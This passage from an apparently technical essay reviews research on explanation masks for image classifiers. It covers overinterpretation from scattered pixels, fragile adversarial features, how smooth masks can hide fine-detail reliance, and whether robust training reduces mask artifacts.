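| Barn drawn in noise | yes | no | no |
| Hole shaped like sunglasses | often | no, but the real sunglasses had the same outline | the real outline, perhaps |
| Checkerboard from downsampling | probably | no, but the pixels it marks are real | the marked pixels, perhaps |
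| Scattered real pixels on grey | yes | the pixels yes, their contrast with the grey no | unknown |
| Letter "R" printed on an X-ray | yes | yes | probably |

A pattern that isn't in the image can't have caused the network's prediction for that image, so Kolek and colleagues are right about the barn. The same argument applies to the frog mask.

A mask can select informative pixels even when the pattern it creates is uninformative. In the linear example from the section on gradient descent, the faint pattern covered exactly the pixels that had raised the original photograph's score for the class. The mask was therefore a correct list of contributions, though useless for finding the object. In a deep network, such a list is reliable only for very small changes, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others.

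Buckner (2020) argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that deep learning needs a theory that separates features of the world from by-products of the network. A lens flare, for example, is present in a photograph and can help predict that the sun was near the edge of the frame, but it isn't an object in the scene. Scientists usually treat such by-products as obstacles, even when they are predictive. An explanation mask may not need this distinction, because a network that relies on lens flares should get a mask that marks them.

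### Confident predictions from scattered pixels

Gupta and colleagues' warning matters because networks don't rely only on things that people recognise. The best-known evidence for this comes from Carter and colleagues, who call the problem overinterpretation. On CIFAR-10, they masked pixels one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss reduced the network's confidence least, until only 5% (about 51 of 1,024) were left. Three networks trained on whole images were slightly more confident about these remnants than about the originals, by 0.012 to 0.035 on average.

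Carter and colleagues trained new classifiers on such remnants and reached 92% to 95% accuracy, but part of this may have come from the positions of the kept pixels. As a control, they trained new networks on a random 5% of each image's pixels, so that the positions carried no information about the class. These networks reached 50% to 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%, so about 51 colour values are enough to classify half of the images. The higher accuracy with the selected pixels could come from better pixels, from their positions or from both.

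On ImageNet, they kept 10% of the pixels and retrained Inception v3, which reached 71.4% accuracy. The original network had 77.5% on whole photographs.

These experiments show that the network responds to the selected pixels and that each of those pixels is present in the photograph, but not that they caused the network's output for the full photograph, because other pixels in it might also have been enough. The search also uses the network's output to decide which pixels to remove, so it can exploit the network's peculiarities much as a mask search does.

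A more recent study used a different search and found less senseless-looking regions. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, compared 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a tool called ReX. It covers combinations of large regions, divides the regions that matter into smaller ones, and repeats this from 20 random starting divisions to rank the pixels. It then restores pixels in order of rank until the network gives its original answer. These are the results for five of the networks, with accuracy measured on the 500 photographs that had labels:

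| Network | Type | Share of the image needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNext-V2 Huge v1 | convolutional | 5.0% | 89.0% |
| EVA Giant | transformer | 5.4% | 89.4% |
| ViT Large | transformer | 9.9% | 90.0% |
| ResNet152-D | convolutional | 13.4% | 82.8% |
| Inception V3 | convolutional | 23.9% | 80.0% |

Kelly and colleagues suspect that the small sets are a sign of overfitting in large networks. They also suggest that networks needing large sets handle masked images less well, which seems at least as plausible because the networks that need few pixels are also more accurate. According to earlier work they cite, ReX's pixels almost always lie on or overlap the object. But Carter and colleagues' pixels on ImageNet were often in the background and along the image border. The senseless look of a small set may therefore come partly from the search that found it.

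The two studies also disagree about misclassified images. Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for these than for correctly classified images, whereas Kelly and colleagues found larger ones, by about 2.6% of the image's area. Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence, while ReX only requires the original label to rank first, so the two sizes don't measure the same thing.

Both studies found that different networks use different sets of pixels. Kelly and colleagues compared the best network from each of five architectures and found that the average overlap between two networks' sets was between 0.14 and 0.30, where 1 means identical sets. For a photograph of a seashell, ResNet152 used a region that shared no pixels with another network's. A person who judges masks by whether they look right would probably reject some of these sets, even though each was enough for its own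 network.

### Predictive but fragile features

Overinterpretation concerns pixels that are already in the image, while *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) studies patterns that an attacker adds. It argues that many attacks work by imitating patterns that people can't see but that occur in ordinary photographs and help to predict the class.

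Their definition uses two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. It is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to each image:

average of min over δ of y·f(x + δ) > 0

Suppose a feature f(x) and a label y are each always +1 or −1, and they match in 90% of images. The average of y·f(x) is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an attacker can use invisible changes to make the feature disagree with the label in every image, the average falls to −1. The feature is predictive but fragile, and ordinary training does not discourage the network from using it.

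To test whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered every training image slightly so that a network assigned it to a different class. They relabelled each image with that class, trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs. Every training label looks wrong to a person. In one version, they chose the new class at random. In the other, the new class depended on the old one, so all dogs might become cats, and the visible content consistently predicted the wrong class.

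Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test photographs:

| Training images | CIFAR-10, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 2026 | Restricted ImageNet, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new class | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

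The last row is the most convincing, because a network that learnt only the visible content would do worse than guessing. The test photographs were also unaltered, so the new networks must have learnt something that occurs in ordinary photographs. This makes the result better evidence than Carter and colleagues' retraining test, in which the test images were masked in the same way as the training images.

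If a mask triggers a fragile feature of this kind, it reveals something the network uses in normal operation. This blurs Fong and Vedaldi's distinction between artifacts and normal behaviour. But the claim that the feature is present in the image still fails. A network may use a faint texture to recognise frogs in general, but a mask that creates that texture on a bird gives no information about the bird.

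Fragile features may also be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful fragile features are, arguing that truly useful features should also be enough to learn good general representations of images.

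Crawford and colleagues add a test of whether an attack uses features that networks share. They train four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and average their outputs. They measure how far this average moves between the original image and the attacked one, and divide by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the attack moves the average about as far as a real change of class would. A value near 0 means the attack exploits a weakness of one network, which they call an adversarial bug.

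When each pixel could change by up to 3/255, 39.6% of successful attacks on an ordinary ResNet50 had a value below 0.1, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. Gradient attacks therefore mostly use shared features when larger changes are allowed. Crawford and colleagues deliberately made attacks that didn't transfer to other copies of the network and trained new networks on them. The new networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs was about the level of guessing, at 11.3% with random new classes and 7.8% with fixed ones.

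The same test could sort mask artifacts. If a masked image changes the output of one network but not of copies trained from other starting weights, the pattern is probably a bug. If it changes the output of them all, the pattern probably imitates something in the data, though the copies might also share a weakness to grey holes or sharp outlines. Carter and colleagues' pixel sets would often fail this test, because most didn't work on a second copy of the network.

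Crawford and colleagues jittered attacked images with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. Images with ordinary attacks kept their false label 95.1% of the time, but 85.7% of those with attacks designed not to transfer went back to their original label. If masks behave similarly, jitter should remove many bugs and leave most patterns based on shared features.

### What a preference for smooth masks can hide

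The usual remedies suppress all fine patterns, whether or not the network relies on them. Suppose a network recognises an image from 51 pixels scattered evenly across it. A compact mask covering 20% of the image keeps about 10 of them, and a compact mask must cover about 90% of the image to keep 90% of them. A search restricted to small, smooth masks can't report the scattered pixels, so it returns whichever compact region scores best. If that region is the object, a user will conclude that the network recognises the object much as a person would.

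Carter and colleagues argue that if a network relies on senseless patterns, an accurate explanation of it should also look senseless. They warn that methods that favour human expectations may mislead users into thinking the network works as intended. Ilyas and colleagues similarly conclude that explanations can't be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as networks depend on fragile features.

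How much a smooth mask hides depends on the network. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, tested networks by suppressing shape, texture or colour in images. Convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, rather than on texture as is commonly believed, and this reliance was weaker with modern training methods or newer architectures. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture. A smooth mask could correctly mark a field in a satellite image without indicating that the field's texture mattered. Suppression tests are a useful complement because they alter the original image directly, and so come closer to testing cause.

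The danger doesn't justify removing the restrictions. Without them, a search can find support for labels the network never assigned, and a user can't tell a real reliance on scattered pixels from an artifact. It is better to run both restricted and unrestricted searches and compare the results. If a small smooth mask preserves the prediction, the marked region is at least sufficient for it. If only an unrestricted mask does, the network may be using fine detail, as with the letter on the X-rays, or the mask may have created a false signal. Changing the marked detail in the original image, or testing the mask on other copies of the network, can help show which.

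### Masks of attacked images

Smooth masks don't hide everything unusual. Fong and Vedaldi computed their standard coarse masks for ordinary photographs and for versions altered by an adversarial attack. In an attacked image, the strange pattern is part of the input and causes the wrong prediction, so all three claims hold.

The masks for attacked images looked abnormal. Fong and Vedaldi trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, to tell from a mask alone whether the image was clean or attacked. With 4,000 training and 1,000 validation examples, it was right 93.6% of the time, far more often than with maps from other explanation methods.

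They also applied each mask to its attacked image to blur the region responsible for the false label. The network's label for the clean image ranked first again in 40.64% of 5,000 cases and was always among the top five. The true label ranked first in 37.32%.

The detection result is good evidence that a coarse mask can register an invisible pattern, though the experiment used only one type of attack. An attacker who knew about the detector might be able to avoid producing abnormal masks. The recovery result is harder to interpret. Blurring any part of an image can destroy a delicate perturbation, and Fong and Vedaldi don't compare their masks with random blurred regions of the same size. They also don't report how often the original label was already among the top five before masking.

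### Robust training and newer architectures

If artifacts come partly from the network, an adversarially trained network might produce fewer of them. Ilyas and colleagues proved, for a simple problem with two overlapping clouds of points, that adversarial training can turn a classifier's gradient towards the direction that separates the two classes. This may explain why the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people. A mask search also relies on the input gradient, so it should benefit too.

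Crawford and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, the smallest change that manipulated shared features was about 0.013 per pixel for an ordinary network and 0.051 for an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network also had fewer bugs when changes were small.

But a mask can change a pixel by 0.4 or more, far beyond the range in which robust training helps. The robust network's accuracy under attack was 61.6% for changes of up to 8/255, 14.2% for up to 16/255 and 1.4% for up to 32/255 (about 0.13). Masks are less flexible than these attacks, though, so they might do less damage. Carter and colleagues also found senseless pixel sets in an adversarially trained network.

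The evidence on vision transformers is even less direct. In *HyenaPixel*, the transformers' masks were smoother, but a smooth mask can still contain artifacts. *Extremal Contours* compares masks for a ResNet-50 and a transformer, but it doesn't count artifacts, and only the ResNet-50 was trained with labels. Kelly and colleagues' results have two possible interpretations. A network that can recognise the right class from only 5% of an image may be better at handling missing pixels, or it may also predict wrong classes from weak evidence.

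None of these studies directly tests whether robust training or a transformer architecture reduces mask artifacts. Such a test would run the same unrestricted search for false labels on two networks that differ only in adversarial training, and on another two that differ only in architecture. Even if the robust network produced cleaner masks, they would explain only that network, so they wouldn't help someone who has to explain an ordinary classifier already in use.
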